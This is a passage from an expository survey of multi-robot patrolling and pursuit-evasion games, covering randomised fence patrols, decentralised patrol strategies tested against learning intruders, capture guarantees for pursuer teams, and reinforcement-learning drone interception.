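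- The robot behind reaches segment 1 if it moves ahead on the first step, so ppd₁ = p. If it turns round first, it has no time to come back.
- It reaches segment 2 only if it moves ahead twice, so ppd₂ = p².
- Only the robot in front can reach segment 3 in time. It has to turn round and then move, so ppd₃ = (1 − p)p.

| Probability of moving ahead, p | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Weakest segment | Average |
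|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees a detection probability of 1/4. Robots that turn less often neglect the segment behind them, and robots that turn more often rarely reach segment 2.

The last column shows how often the patrol catches an intruder that picks an empty segment at random. Robots that never turn catch it two times in three, while robots with p = 1/2 catch it only one time in three. Turning back makes the patrol harder to exploit, but the robots cover less new ground.

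### Finding the best rule in polynomial time

For longer gaps, Agmon and colleagues calculate the detection probabilities with a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. They treat the robots as standing still while a segment slides towards or away from them. Each segment has two states, one for each direction of travel. With probability p the segment slides one place along, and with probability 1 − p it switches direction. A segment that reaches a robot enters a "detected" state and stays there, so repeat visits are not counted.

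With d segments, the chain has 2d + 1 states. A matrix M holds the probabilities of moving between states in one step, and raising M to the power t gives the probability of reaching "detected" within t steps. Because the calculation keeps p as a symbol, it produces one polynomial in p for each segment, like the three in the small case.

The last step is to find the p at which the lowest of these curves is highest. This must be either a peak of the lowest curve or a point where two curves cross, so a computer can list all such points, discard those where another curve is lower, and keep the best. In the small case, the curves p² and p(1 − p) cross at p = 1/2. The computation grows at most as the fourth power of the spacing between robots. Adding robots to a given loop shortens the spacing and makes the problem easier, unlike in general team problems. The computation is limited because the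 team is restricted to strategies described by a single number.

Agmon and colleagues ran the method on gaps of 16 segments, with intruders who needed 9 to 15 steps. The best p was always above 0.8, so the robots turned back on fewer than one step in five. The guarantee was better against slower intruders and fell towards zero as t approached half the gap.

They also considered robots on rails, which can reverse without turning round. For a gap of 16 and an intruder needing 12 steps, the best rule was to move right with probability 0.707 and left otherwise. Choosing each direction with equal probability would make each move harder to predict, but the robots would tend to stay near where they started and neglect the middle of the gap.

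These rules are optimal among strategies with a fixed p. Agmon and colleagues leave open whether robots could do better by considering more of their past moves. The method also assumes that the intruder gains the same from every segment.

An open fence, which has two ends, is harder to patrol than a loop. Each robot goes back and forth along its own stretch, and the longest wait between visits is almost twice that on a loop of the same length. The chance of detection also depends on where the robot is in its stretch, so the best p must be calculated separately for each position.

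### What the robots must do together

Agmon and colleagues prove that the robots should keep equal distances and all move in the same direction at the same speed. A shorter gap between two robots improves detection everywhere inside it, but the gaps around a loop always add up to the same total. Shortening one therefore lengthens another, and an intruder with full knowledge of the patrol will go to the longer gap. The result still holds when the robots' sensors sometimes miss an intruder.

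The robots can calculate p before the patrol starts, and each can watch its own segment without help. But they must all turn at the same time, so they need a joint random draw at every step. A central controller or radio contact can provide it, as can a shared random seed if the robots also stay synchronised. Agmon and colleagues leave for future work the case of distributed teams that cannot rely on communication.

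Without a joint draw, the guarantee in the small case falls from 1/4 to zero. Two robots patrol a loop of eight segments, with three empty segments on each side, and each robot tosses its own coin at p = 1/2. Half the time, one robot turns on the first step while the other moves ahead, which leaves both with their backs to a gap of four empty segments. Neither can reach the middle two segments of that gap within two steps, because turning round takes the first step. An intruder who can see the robots waits for such a moment and always gets through. The loss is much larger than in the three-target game because this intruder can watch for the worst outcome of the draws before attacking.

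### Patrols that decide for themselves

Most buildings are not simple loops, so researchers usually represent a building as a graph, with a node for each place that needs watching and an edge for each route between two places. They judge a patrol by idleness, the time since a robot last visited a node, and try to keep either the average or the maximum idleness low.

A central planner can send a single robot round the shortest tour of all the nodes. With more robots, it can space them along one tour or give each its own part of the building. Ward and colleagues note that such plans can be close to optimal, but that the planner has to recalculate them when a robot fails or the building changes. Planners can also calculate random movement rules for a graph in advance, but these methods almost always handle only one robot.

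In a decentralised patrol, each robot chooses its next node during the task. *Distributed On-Line Dynamic Task Assignment for Multi-Robot Patrolling* (Farinelli, Iocchi and Nardi, 2017) presents DTAP, an auction-based strategy. A robot picks a node that has gone unvisited for a long time and is not too far away, then announces it to its teammates along with a bid. The bid is lower if the robot is responsible for few nodes and they lie close to the new one. The robot goes there only if no teammate bids lower.

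*Cooperative Multi-Robot Patrol with Bayesian Learning* (Portugal and Rocha, 2016) presents the Concurrent Bayesian Learning Strategy (CBLS). At each node, a robot uses Bayes' rule to score the neighbouring nodes, based on the typical time between visits to each one and a weight for the route to it. The robot adjusts these weights as it patrols, favouring routes to nodes with fewer visits, and it avoids any nearby node that a teammate has announced it will visit next.

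Yan and Zhang (2016) introduced Expected Reactive (ER) in *Multi-robot patrol*. Robots share information to estimate each node's future idleness, which helps them avoid choosing the same node. According to Kobayashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) in *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness*, each robot then weighs how much a node needs a visit against the travel required to reach it.

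All three strategies aim to visit every node often, and none models an opponent. Farinelli and colleagues explicitly exclude intruders from their problem. None of the strategies uses randomness to hide a robot's next move, although delays and detours make real patrols less regular than the rules alone would make them.

### Testing the patrols against five intruders

Ward and colleagues tested how well these patrols resist an intruder. They simulated DTAP, CBLS, ER and a random strategy in which each robot moves to a random neighbouring node that no teammate has announced as its target. They recorded 50 hours of patrol for each strategy on each of three maps with teams of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 robots, for a total of 3,000 hours.

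They then played the recordings to five model intruders. An attack succeeded if no robot came to the chosen node for 30, 90 or 180 seconds, depending on the trial. Each intruder had one attempt and a time limit of 5, 20 or 60 minutes. Four of the intruders were described earlier. One attacks at random, one follows a departing robot, one foresees every move and one trains a neural network while it watches. The fifth is an older learning model that estimates the chance of success in different situations. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over all maps, team sizes and time settings.

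| Patrol strategy | Random | Follows a robot | Foresees every move | Earlier learner | Neural-network learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP | 42 | 57 | 86 | 41 | 64 |
| ER | 52 | 42 | 99 | 50 | 66 |
| CBLS | 57 | 25 | 99 | 58 | 71 |
| Random movement | 60 | 25 | 100 | 58 | 74 |

The neural-network learner succeeded more often than any other realistic intruder against all four strategies. It did best against random movement and worst against DTAP. The intruder that foresees every move attacks as soon as an opening appears, so its success rate is the share of trials that had any opening. It found one in at least 99% of trials against every strategy except DTAP.

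Adding robots made a larger difference than changing the strategy:

| Robots | Random intruder succeeds | Neural-network learner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 91% |
| 2 | 69% | 83% |
| 4 | 53% | 70% |
| 8 | 35% | 55% |
| 12 | 25% | 44% |

Watching the patrol helped the intruder more when the team was large. Against a single robot, where most attacks succeed anyway, the learning intruder did only 9 percentage points better than the random one. Against twelve robots, which leave fewer openings, it did 19 points better.

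The learner also did better when it had longer to watch, succeeding in 60% of trials with a five-minute limit and 76% with a one-hour limit. Its success rate fell from 88% when the break-in took 30 seconds to 49% when it took three minutes.

### Why random movement did worst

The random intruder's success rate measures how often a place chosen at random, at a random time, stays unvisited long enough for an attack. The rate was 60% against random movement and 42% against DTAP, so randomly moving robots were easier to get past even for an intruder that had learned nothing.

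A single robot on a ring of n nodes shows how slowly random movement covers ground. Suppose it tosses a fair coin at each step to decide which neighbour to visit. Whenever it reaches a new node, it is at one end of the stretch it has already covered. If that stretch contains k nodes, the robot needs k more steps on average to reach another new one. Adding these up, it takes

1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

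steps on average to visit every node. On a ring of 20 nodes that is 190 steps, compared with 19 for a robot that keeps going in one direction. Several robots would cover the ring faster, but if they move at random, they may still leave part of it empty for a long time.

The learner could exploit these gaps without predicting the coin tosses. At each moment, its network receives the idleness of every node and measures of how near the robots are and how fast they are approaching. If no robot is within 90 seconds of a node, a 90-second attack there will succeed whatever the robots draw next. Ward and colleagues conclude that the learning intruders could easily exploit the large areas that randomly moving robots left empty. They recommend that patrols designed to resist such intruders give some weight to efficient coverage, even if this makes the robots more predictable.

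Random movement did protect the patrol against one kind of attack. The intruder that strikes just behind a departing robot succeeded in only 25% of trials, because the robots often went straight back to the node they had left. CBLS robots often did the same, and the intruder again succeeded in 25% of trials. DTAP robots do not double back in this way, and the same intruder succeeded against them 57% of the time, more often than by attacking at random. Agmon and colleagues' fence patrol has the same weakness when the robots never turn.

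Both sets of results favour a patrol that covers its ground steadily and occasionally doubles back. On the perimeter, the calculation gives the best balance between the two for a given gap and intruder, and with gaps of 16 segments the best robots kept going in the same direction more than 80% of the time. No comparable method exists for a large team on a general graph. None of Ward and colleagues' four strategies has a setting that trades coverage for unpredictability, so their experiment cannot show how much randomness would be best.

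Unpredictable robots can also cause problems for the people who run them. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that multi-robot systems remain rare in real use partly because operators find it hard to predict what a team will do. Their patrol strategy is decentralised, but the robots take account of how urgently they need to report to a base station. Some end up patrolling near the base and passing on reports from those further away.

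An intruder could also learn a robot's next destination by reading its messages, even if the robot had chosen it at random. DTAP and CBLS robots, and those moving at random, announce where they are going next so that teammates can avoid the same node. Ward and colleagues' intruders see positions and idleness but do not intercept messages.

### Real rovers and recorded patrols

To check the simulations, Ward and colleagues had three wheeled rovers patrol an office using the random strategy. They recorded 25 periods of 20 minutes and played them to the same five intruders. With the full 20 minutes available, the random intruder and the neural-network learner had these success rates:

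| Time needed to break in | Random intruder | Neural-network learner |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 80% | 92% |
| 90 seconds | 72% | 84% |
| 180 seconds | 56% | 68% |

The learner's lead is about as large as in simulation, but each trial counts for four percentage points, so a 12-point gap is a difference of three attacks. For 30-second attacks, the intruder that follows a departing robot succeeded every time and beat the learner. Ward and colleagues say that the sample is too small for strong conclusions. The rovers used only the random strategy, so the test also cannot confirm that DTAP, ER or CBLS would do better on real robots.

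In both experiments, the intruders reacted to patrols that could not react to them, because Ward and colleagues had recorded all the robots' movements before any intruder model saw them. A robot could not notice someone loitering, call a teammate over or change its route after a break-in elsewhere, and an intruder could not lure the robots away with a false alarm. The success rates therefore apply to patient observers facing a patrol that cannot detect them.

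Some other assumptions favour the intruder. It always sees every robot's position, which would be hard to arrange in a real building, and it can appear at any node without anyone noticing. Ward and colleagues justify this by imagining a trusted person who has turned against the organisation and whose presence raises no suspicion until the attack begins. Other assumptions limit the intruder, which treats all nodes as equally good targets and gets only one attempt.

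No centrally planned patrol faced the same intruders, so the experiments do not measure how much performance the teams lost by decentralising. A planner that kept the robots on a fixed tour might have left fewer openings than DTAP, but a learning intruder could have worked out the timetable.

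## Several pursuers and one evader

Ward and colleagues tested recorded patrols, which could not respond to an intruder. In a chase, the pursuers and the evader, the robot they are trying to catch, continually respond to each other. Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020), in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*, describe the usual mathematical treatment, a differential game. Every player continuously chooses how to move, and each team looks for a strategy that guarantees a result whatever the opponent does. They point out that a team's best strategy requires very close cooperation.

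A team can sometimes guarantee a capture with little coordination. In one well-studied chase, three pursuers are certain to catch the evader even though each ignores the other two.

### A triangle that can only shrink

*Cooperative versus decentralized strategies in three-pursuer single-evader games* (Casini and Garulli, 2020) analyses a chase on an infinite plane without obstacles. All four robots move at the same speed and can turn instantly. Every pursuer sees where the evader is and which way it is moving. The evader starts inside the triangle formed by the pursuers, because from outside it could run straight away from them and never be caught.

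The evader's Voronoi cell is the set of points closer to the evader than to any pursuer. Since the speeds are equal, these are also the points the evader can reach before any pursuer. The boundary between the evader and one pursuer is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them. Three such lines enclose the evader in a triangular cell, with one side for each pursuer.

Each pursuer follows a rule that B. Pshenichnyi published in 1976:

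- If the evader moves towards the pursuer's side of the cell, the pursuer makes the mirror-image move. The side stays where it is.
- Otherwise, the pursuer copies the evader's move exactly. The side then moves with the evader and cuts a strip off the cell, unless the evader is running parallel to it.

Suppose the evader is at (0, 0) and a pursuer is at (4, 0), so the pursuer's side of the evader's cell is the line x = 2. If the evader moves to (1, 1), the pursuer mirrors it by moving to (3, 1), and the line halfway between them is still x = 2. If the evader instead moves to (−1, 0), the pursuer copies it by moving to (3, 0), and the line shifts to x = 1. Mirroring or copying the evader in this way keeps the cell from growing, whatever the evader does.

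The same rule guarantees capture. Let θ be the angle between the evader's direction of travel and the direction from the evader to a pursuer. For each metre the evader travels, that pursuer gets 2 cos θ metres closer if θ is less than 90°, and otherwise stays at the same distance. The directions from the evader to the three pursuers never change under the rule. Because the evader started inside the pursuers' triangle, any direction it takes is less than 90° from at least one of these directions. The sum of the three distances therefore falls by at least a fixed amount for each metre the evader travels, until a pursuer reaches it.

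For example, if three pursuers stand evenly spaced, 10 metres from the evader, their distances to it add up to 30 metres. If everyone moves at one metre per second, this sum falls most slowly when the evader runs parallel to a side of its cell, at a rate of 2 cos 30°, or about 1.73 metres per second. The chase therefore lasts at most 30/1.73 ≈ 17.3 seconds.

An evader that knows the rule can last that long but no longer. Casini and Garulli work out its best response, which in this example has three legs of about 5.8 metres each. The evader runs parallel to one side until it almost reaches the edge of its cell, follows the edge to a corner, and then turns back along the first side until the cell closes around it. In their model, the evader always moves at full speed. If it stopped, the pursuers would have no move to mirror or copy and would have to head straight for it.

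In the three-target game, the guards lost coverage when they chose separately, because the value of one guard's position depended on where the other stood. Here, each side of the cell depends only on the evader and one pursuer, so each pursuer can handle its own side without knowing what its teammates are doing. The pursuers also don't need random numbers, because they respond to each of the evader's moves as it happens.

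### How much time cooperation could save

Casini and Garulli compare this rule with the best strategy for pursuers who know everyone's position and choose their moves together. In both cases, the evader knows the full state of the game and plays its best response. Cooperation cannot delay the capture, and they prove that it can reduce the time needed by at most half.

The proof uses the longest side of the evader's cell, which is l metres long. An evader moving at one metre per second lasts at most l seconds against the decentralised rule. Against any team, however well coordinated, it can last at least l/2 seconds by running to the farther end of that side, which is at least l/2 metres away and which it reaches before any pursuer.

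The possible saving is usually smaller. In the evenly spaced example, Casini and Garulli's more precise bound shows that the evader can avoid capture for at least 15 seconds against any team, so cooperation could shorten the 17.3-second chase by at most 13%. For their other three example positions, cooperation could save at most 3%, 10% and 31%. They left open the problem of finding a cooperative strategy that achieves these savings.

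Cooperation can halve the chase time when the cell is a long, flat triangle with the evader near the middle. Under the decentralised rule, the evader runs to one end of the cell. The pursuer behind it has only been copying its moves, so the evader still has room to run back. A cooperating pursuer would step across the narrow cell at the start and close off the end that the evader was leaving, so the chase would be over when the evader reached the other end. To do this, the pursuer has to know which side of the cell is longest, which depends on the positions of all three pursuers.

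### Catching an evader whose heading is unknown

To mirror the evader's move, a pursuer must see which way the evader is going at that moment. Patra, Surve and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies*, but their pursuers must be faster than the evader. Each pursuer knows everyone's position and the evader's top speed, which is a fraction μ < 1 of the pursuers' speed. There are three or more pursuers, and they again start with the evader surrounded.

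While the evader is inside the polygon formed by the pursuers, every pursuer heads straight for it. If the evader reaches the line between two neighbouring pursuers, those two turn outwards by an angle φ, with sin φ at least μ, while the others keep heading straight for the evader. The line then moves outwards at least as fast as the evader can run, so the evader cannot cross it. Each pursuer can choose its angle without communicating.

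The angle also has an upper limit, so that the two pursuers keep getting closer while they hold the line. If the evader has 70% of their speed, any angle between about 44° and 73° works. With the pursuers' speed set to 1, the sum of the distances between the n pursuers and the evader falls by at least n(1 − μ) per second. If the sum is D at the start and a pursuer captures the evader by coming within distance r, the chase lasts at most

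(D − nr) / (n(1 − μ)).

Patra and colleagues simulated three pursuers moving at 1 metre per second, with μ = 0.7 and r = 0.3 metres. The evader started between 1 and 1.5 metres from each of them.

| Evader's behaviour | Capture time in simulation | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from the nearest pursuer | 1.25 s | 3.10 s |
| Switches between the boundary and the interior | 1.20 s | 3.10 s |
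| Moves erratically, steered by a person | 1.19 s | 3.10 s |
| Heads for the nearest side and stays on it | 1.15 s | 3.10 s |
| Stands still | 0.50 s | 0.93 s |

They also ran 100 random starts against the evader that stays on the nearest side, and their pursuers took 1.04 seconds on average. An earlier method, which recalculates an optimal plan at every step, took 40.34 seconds. That method confines each pursuer to its own sector, which can prevent the pursuer from heading straight for the evader.

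All five evaders are simple, but the guarantee covers any evader that stays within the speed limit. The full proof also assumes that the evader's velocity changes without sudden jumps. The upper bound on capture time grows to infinity as the evader's speed approaches the pursuers' speed. At equal speeds, two pursuers can hold the line only by moving straight outwards, which brings them no closer to the evader. Patra and colleagues leave the equal-speed case open, but Casini and Garulli's pursuers can handle it because they see the evader's heading.

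### Obstacles and faster evaders

Both guarantees apply to an evader that is already surrounded on open ground. *OA-ECBVC* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a decentralised method for pursuers that start anywhere and must avoid obstacles. Each pursuer draws a box centred on the evader and large enough to reach the most distant pursuers. It then finds its own Voronoi cell inside the box, trims the cell to leave room for its body and any obstacles, and heads for the cell's centre. Because the evader is in the middle of the box, this spreads the pursuers around it. Once they surround the evader, the box shrinks and brings them closer to it. The argument that the pursuers will surround the evader assumes that they can outmanoeuvre it.

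A faster evader on open ground can escape through any gap between pursuers and keep running. Walls and obstacles give slower pursuers a chance, but they also complicate the geometry. *AMBUSH* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a Voronoi method on three cluttered maps against an evader 1.6 times as fast as the pursuers, and the method failed in every trial. Real drones also have momentum and noisy sensors, and exact solutions of differential games become impractical as the number of players grows. Many researchers therefore train pursuers in simulation instead of deriving a rule for them.

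### Training when the evader learns too

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error in a simulator, where the robots receive rewards and the learning algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Centralised training with decentralised execution usually uses two kinds of neural network. The policy network chooses a robot's action from that robot's observations. The value network, or critic, predicts the team's future reward from the full state of the game.

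After each action, the algorithm compares the result with the critic's prediction. If the result was better than predicted, it makes the action more likely in similar situations. The same action can turn out well or badly depending on things a robot can't see, such as a teammate's mistake or a sudden turn by the evader. A critic that has this information can account for it, so the algorithm is less likely to attribute a bad result to the wrong robot. The critic is needed only during training.

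During training, each robot samples its own action from the probabilities its policy network produces, so the robots' strategies are independent. This probably hurts the team less in a chase, where robots that see each other can correct a mismatch at the next step.

Training the pursuers becomes unstable when the evader learns at the same time, because the transition probabilities in their Dec-POMDP change each time the evader improves. A pursuit strategy that worked earlier in training may fail later.

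Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, observed this process in a simulated contest between one pursuing drone and one evading drone. The pursuer improved first but adapted too closely to a predictable evader. Its score collapsed when the evader learned to dodge, then recovered when the pursuer found a new way to catch it. This cycle repeated several times before both scores levelled off. They suggest that the two policies were approaching a Nash equilibrium, but stable scores do not prove it, because a different evader might still find a weakness in the pursuer.

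Self-play is a common way to organise this kind of training. One side's policy stays frozen while the other trains against it, and then they swap. A side that only faces the latest opponent may forget how to beat earlier ones. In the two-door game, for example, if the intruder is trying the narrow door, the robot learns to guard it. The intruder then switches to the wide door, the robot follows, and the intruder goes back to the narrow door. Because each side keeps learning the best response to the other's last choice, the robot never settles on its maxmin strategy of guarding the narrow door a third of the time.

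In fictitious self-play, each side learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. In the two-door game, the robot's share of nights at the narrow door settles at a third. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this kind of averaging finds optimal strategies in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

Training against a population applies the same idea to neural networks. Each side keeps a pool of frozen copies of its earlier policies, and the other side trains against a mixture of them. Prioritised fictitious self-play samples the stronger opponents more often.

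### Three drones with nets

Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a population to train three pursuers against one evader. Each pursuer carries a rigid round net beneath it and captures the evader by bringing the net close enough. All four drones have the same flying ability. They start at random positions in a simulated arena of 32 by 32 by 16 metres, and the pursuers have ten seconds to capture the evader. The evader receives a penalty for leaving a smaller central space of 12 by 12 by 6 metres, because it would otherwise hide along the walls.

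The three pursuers run copies of the same policy network. Each one observes its own motion, the relative positions and velocities of the other drones, and its distance from the boundaries. It controls its total thrust and how fast it rotates. During training, the critic also receives the exact state of every drone and the evader's current action.

Half the training episodes are against the latest opponent, and the rest are against opponents from the pool. The pursuers' score against an evader is close to 1 if they catch it quickly and 0 if it survives or a pursuer crashes. A pool opponent's chance of selection is proportional to (1 − score)², so one against which the pursuers score 0.5 is selected 25 times as often as one against which they score 0.9. Each side trained for 5 billion simulated steps. The whole process took about five and a half hours on a computer with one high-end graphics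 card.

Gavin and Bronz then matched different pursuers with different evaders for 10,000 episodes per pairing. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the pursuers caught the evader without a crash.

| Pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader trained against the latest opponent | Evader trained against a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 71.9 | 64.7 | 20.0 |
| Trained against a scripted evader | 65.2 | 23.0 | 3.5 |
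| Trained against the latest opponent | 69.3 | 50.9 | 22.5 |
| Trained against a pool | 88.1 | 93.3 | 88.4 |

The hand-written rule steers each drone to intercept the evader while avoiding teammates and boundaries. The scripted evader flies away from the pursuers and the walls.

Pursuers trained against the scripted evader did much worse against new evaders. They caught the strongest one in only 3.5% of episodes. It lasted the full ten seconds in only 12%, because most of the other episodes ended when one or more pursuers crashed. A policy that can follow a predictable target may endanger its own team when the target turns more sharply.

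Pursuers trained against a pool did much better against evaders they had not trained against. Their catch rates were 88.1% and 93.3% against the two shown in the table, and 91.3% against an evader trained to escape scripted pursuers. Their lowest rate, 76.9%, was against an evader that chose a velocity and left the detailed flying to a conventional controller. That evader almost never escaped, but in 14.3% of episodes it crashed by itself, which did not count as a catch.

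The trained pursuers rarely surrounded the evader as the Voronoi rule requires. They usually attacked one after another, with one drone speeding in while the other two approached more slowly in case it missed. They also split up and pushed the evader towards the edge of its space, anticipating that it would turn back. Gavin and Bronz suggest that the small space already left the evader few ways out, so the pursuers had little need to learn to surround it. The catch rates may therefore not hold for an evader with more room.

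All these results come from simulations with exact information about every drone's position and velocity. Gavin and colleagues flew their one-against-one policies indoors in a scaled-down version of the task, but those flights did not test teamwork. Neither experiment included a central planner, so the results cannot show how much the pursuers lost by deciding separately.

### Chasing with laser scanners

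Drones outside a simulator have to detect obstacles themselves. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, trained pursuers to steer directly from laser scans. Each pursuer turns its scan into a coarse panoramic image that shows how close obstacles are in every direction. A second image marks where the evader is likely to go, which attracts the pursuer, and where teammates are heading, which repels it. The policy network uses both images and the drone's own motion to choose a velocity ten times a second.

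Each pursuer makes its own decisions but relies on the others to send their positions and velocities by radio, along with the evader's position if they can see it. When none of them can see it, a small network predicts its path from earlier sightings.

The evader was scripted throughout. It moved away from pursuers and obstacles and often followed walls. In simulation, two pursuers with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second chased it around a circular arena with a 9-metre radius. They had 30 seconds to come within 1.4 metres of it. Li and colleagues varied the evader's speed from 0.8 to 1.6 metres per second and placed up to nine obstacles in the arena, with 150 runs for each setting. The pursuers succeeded in at least 94% of runs in every setting, including those where the evader was twice as fast.

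A single trained pursuer never caught the faster evader in an empty arena. Two pursuers succeeded because they learned to trap it against the boundary, a tactic that would not work on open ground. With nine obstacles, even a single pursuer caught the fastest evader in 72% of runs, because the obstacles sometimes trapped it.

One policy worked for teams of two, three and four pursuing drones without retraining. In an empty arena, with the evader moving at 2 metres per second, all three team sizes always succeeded, and larger teams finished the chase sooner. With six obstacles, the success rate was about 92% for two pursuers and 90% for four.

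Li and colleagues also tested the policy outdoors, with two pursuing drones and one evader, without further training. The drones detected real obstacles with their own laser scanners, and the system added an artificial circular wall to their scans to keep the chase within bounds. A positioning system shared by all the drones supplied the evader's location, so the pursuers did not have to detect it themselves. The flights show that the policy can work on real hardware, but Li and colleagues report no success rate for them. The tests also do not show how the pursuers would do against an evader that had learned to exploit them.

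### An ambush with a central planner

Chen and colleagues' AMBUSH system is more centralised. One computer plans for the whole team, using the map and the positions of all the robots. Some pursuers hide near the corners of obstacles, where the evader cannot see them. Others block the gaps between obstacles and drive the evader towards the hidden robots.

The planner first lists the useful gaps and hiding places, along with the ways of assigning pursuers to them that would enclose the evader. It then searches possible plans by simulating how the chase might continue. A neural network, trained on earlier searches, suggests which assignments to examine first and estimates how well they will turn out. The system replans when the evader breaks out, the pursuers get into position too early, or too much time has passed.

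The time needed to list the assignments grows quickly with the size of the team. With 12 obstacles, it took about 57 seconds for four pursuers and almost 14 minutes for seven. With 17 obstacles, it took 70 minutes for seven pursuers. The system can do this work before the chase begins, unless the map changes quickly.

The evader in these tests was 1.2 to 2 times as fast as the pursuers. Chen and colleagues tried two scripted evaders, one that flees from the pursuers it remembers seeing and one that also looks for a well-connected place to run to. They also let people steer the evader, some seeing only what the evader could see and others seeing the whole map. They ran five trials in each setting.

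| Evader in simulation | Evader's speed relative to pursuers | Captures |
|---|---|---|
| Either scripted evader | 1.2 to 2 | 100% |
| Person with the evader's view | Not specified | 60% |
| Person with a view of the whole map | 1.2 | 40% |
| Person with a view of the whole map | 1.6 | 20% |
| Person with a view of the whole map | 2 | 0% |

With five trials, each capture changes the rate by 20 percentage points, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern is still informative. An ambush depends on hiding, and a player who sees the whole map knows where the robots are hidden. The system caught every scripted evader, but people sometimes escaped, even with a limited view.

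Tests in an arena five metres square, with three small wheeled robots chasing a fourth, produced a similar result. The pursuers caught a scripted evader in 14.7 seconds and an evader steered by a person with a limited view in 12.85 seconds, but failed to catch one steered by a person with a full view within 60 seconds. Twenty cameras tracked all the robots, and a central computer planned their routes.

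Chen and colleagues compared AMBUSH with a decentralised team that had learned its policy by reinforcement learning. On two of the three maps, both systems caught the evader every time. On the third map, which was new to both, the learned team caught it in one trial out of five, while AMBUSH caught it every time. The learned team had trained against an evader 1.6 times as fast as the pursuers, and its success rate fell to 40% when the evader was more than 1.8 times as fast.

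The neural network in AMBUSH also had to deal with unfamiliar maps, but it only guides the search. The planner can check a suggestion against the actual map before acting, whereas a learned policy turns observations directly into actions. This check takes time, and AMBUSH needed 19 to 29 milliseconds for each decision, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the learned team. The comparison does not isolate the effect of decentralising, because the two systems also choose their moves differently.

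### Proven limits and measured catch rates

The 17.3 seconds in the three-pursuer example is guaranteed against every evader, as long as the speeds, starting positions and observations match the model, whereas the 88.4% catch rate applies only to one evader in one simulator. Population training makes a team harder to exploit, but it doesn't establish the maxmin value, because an evader outside the training pool may do better than those in it.

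Robinson's theorem does not fill this gap because it covers games between two players, and a team whose members draw their actions separately does not count as one player. The theorem also assumes that each side can find an exact best response, but a neural network finds only an approximate one. The pool contains a limited number of past opponents, so it may miss tactics that neither side has discovered.

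Gavin and Bronz's comparison gives some evidence about unfamiliar evaders, but all its evaders had finished training before the matches began. A harder test would freeze the pursuers and train a new evader against them until it stopped improving. Its escape rate would show how much the team could lose to an opponent trained against it. The team's catch rate in this test would still be only an upper limit on what it can guarantee, since a better evader might exist.

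## Many defenders and many intruders on a perimeter

In the chases above, every pursuer was after the same evader. When several intruders approach a building from different sides, the defenders must also decide who goes after whom. *Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games* (Shishika, Paulos and Kumar, 2019) studies a version of this problem that is simple enough to solve.

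The defenders move along the edge of a convex area, such as the outer wall of a building, while the intruders move freely outside it. There are more defenders than intruders, and the defenders are at least as fast. All the robots can turn instantly and always see each other's positions. A defender captures an intruder by touching it, which removes both from the game. The intruders try to maximise Q, the number of intruders that reach the edge uncaught, and the defenders try to minimise it.

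Solving the whole game at once is impractical. Describing the positions of six defenders and five intruders takes 16 numbers, one for each defender and two for each intruder. Trying ten values of each number would mean examining 10¹⁶ combinations, compared with 1,000 for one defender and one intruder. Researchers therefore solve games with one or two defenders and use the results to assign defenders to intruders.

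Games with few players can capture much of what matters in larger ones. *Multiplayer reach-avoid differential games with simple motions* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reviews a related game in which the pursuers are faster than the evaders and can leave the line they are guarding. However large the team is, at most two pursuers determine whether it can stop a given evader on a flat field, and at most three do in three dimensions.

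### One defender and one intruder

Shishika and Kumar (2019), in *Perimeter-defense Game on Arbitrary Convex Shapes*, solve the smallest game by comparing arrival times. Let the defender's speed be 1 and the intruder's speed be ν, which is at most 1. For any point B on the wall, the intruder's lead is

J(B) = (distance along the wall from the defender to B) − (distance from the intruder to B) / ν.

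If J(B) is positive, the intruder can reach B first. Its best entry point is where its lead is largest, and on a straight wall its path meets the wall there at an angle φ with cos φ = ν. A very slow intruder should therefore run almost straight at the wall, and one nearly as fast as the defender should run almost parallel to the wall.

Suppose a defender stands at a long, straight wall and moves at 1 metre per second. An intruder that moves at 0.8 metres per second is 3 metres from the wall and 3 metres to the defender's right. If the intruder runs straight in, it needs 3.75 seconds and the defender gets there in 3. If it slants away from the defender at the best angle, it runs 5 metres in 6.25 seconds and reaches the wall 4 metres further along. The defender needs 7 seconds to cover the 7 metres to that point, so the intruder gets in.

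For an intruder h metres from this wall and x metres to the side, the largest lead is

x − h √(1 − ν²) / ν,

which is x − 0.75h at this speed. The defender can stop the intruder if x is no more than 0.75h, so it can deal with a wider range of intruders when they are further out.

Shishika and Kumar show that running the other way round a closed perimeter to the entry point doesn't help the defender, because the intruder can switch to an entry point on the other side, where its lead is larger than it was at the start. The intruder's strategy depends only on the current positions, so it can keep adjusting as the defender moves.

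### What two defenders can do together

Now put two defenders 10 metres apart on the wall, with an intruder halfway between them.

| Intruder's distance from the wall | One defender alone | Both defenders together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | Fails | Fail |
| 5 metres | Fails | Succeed |
| 7 metres | Succeeds | Succeed |

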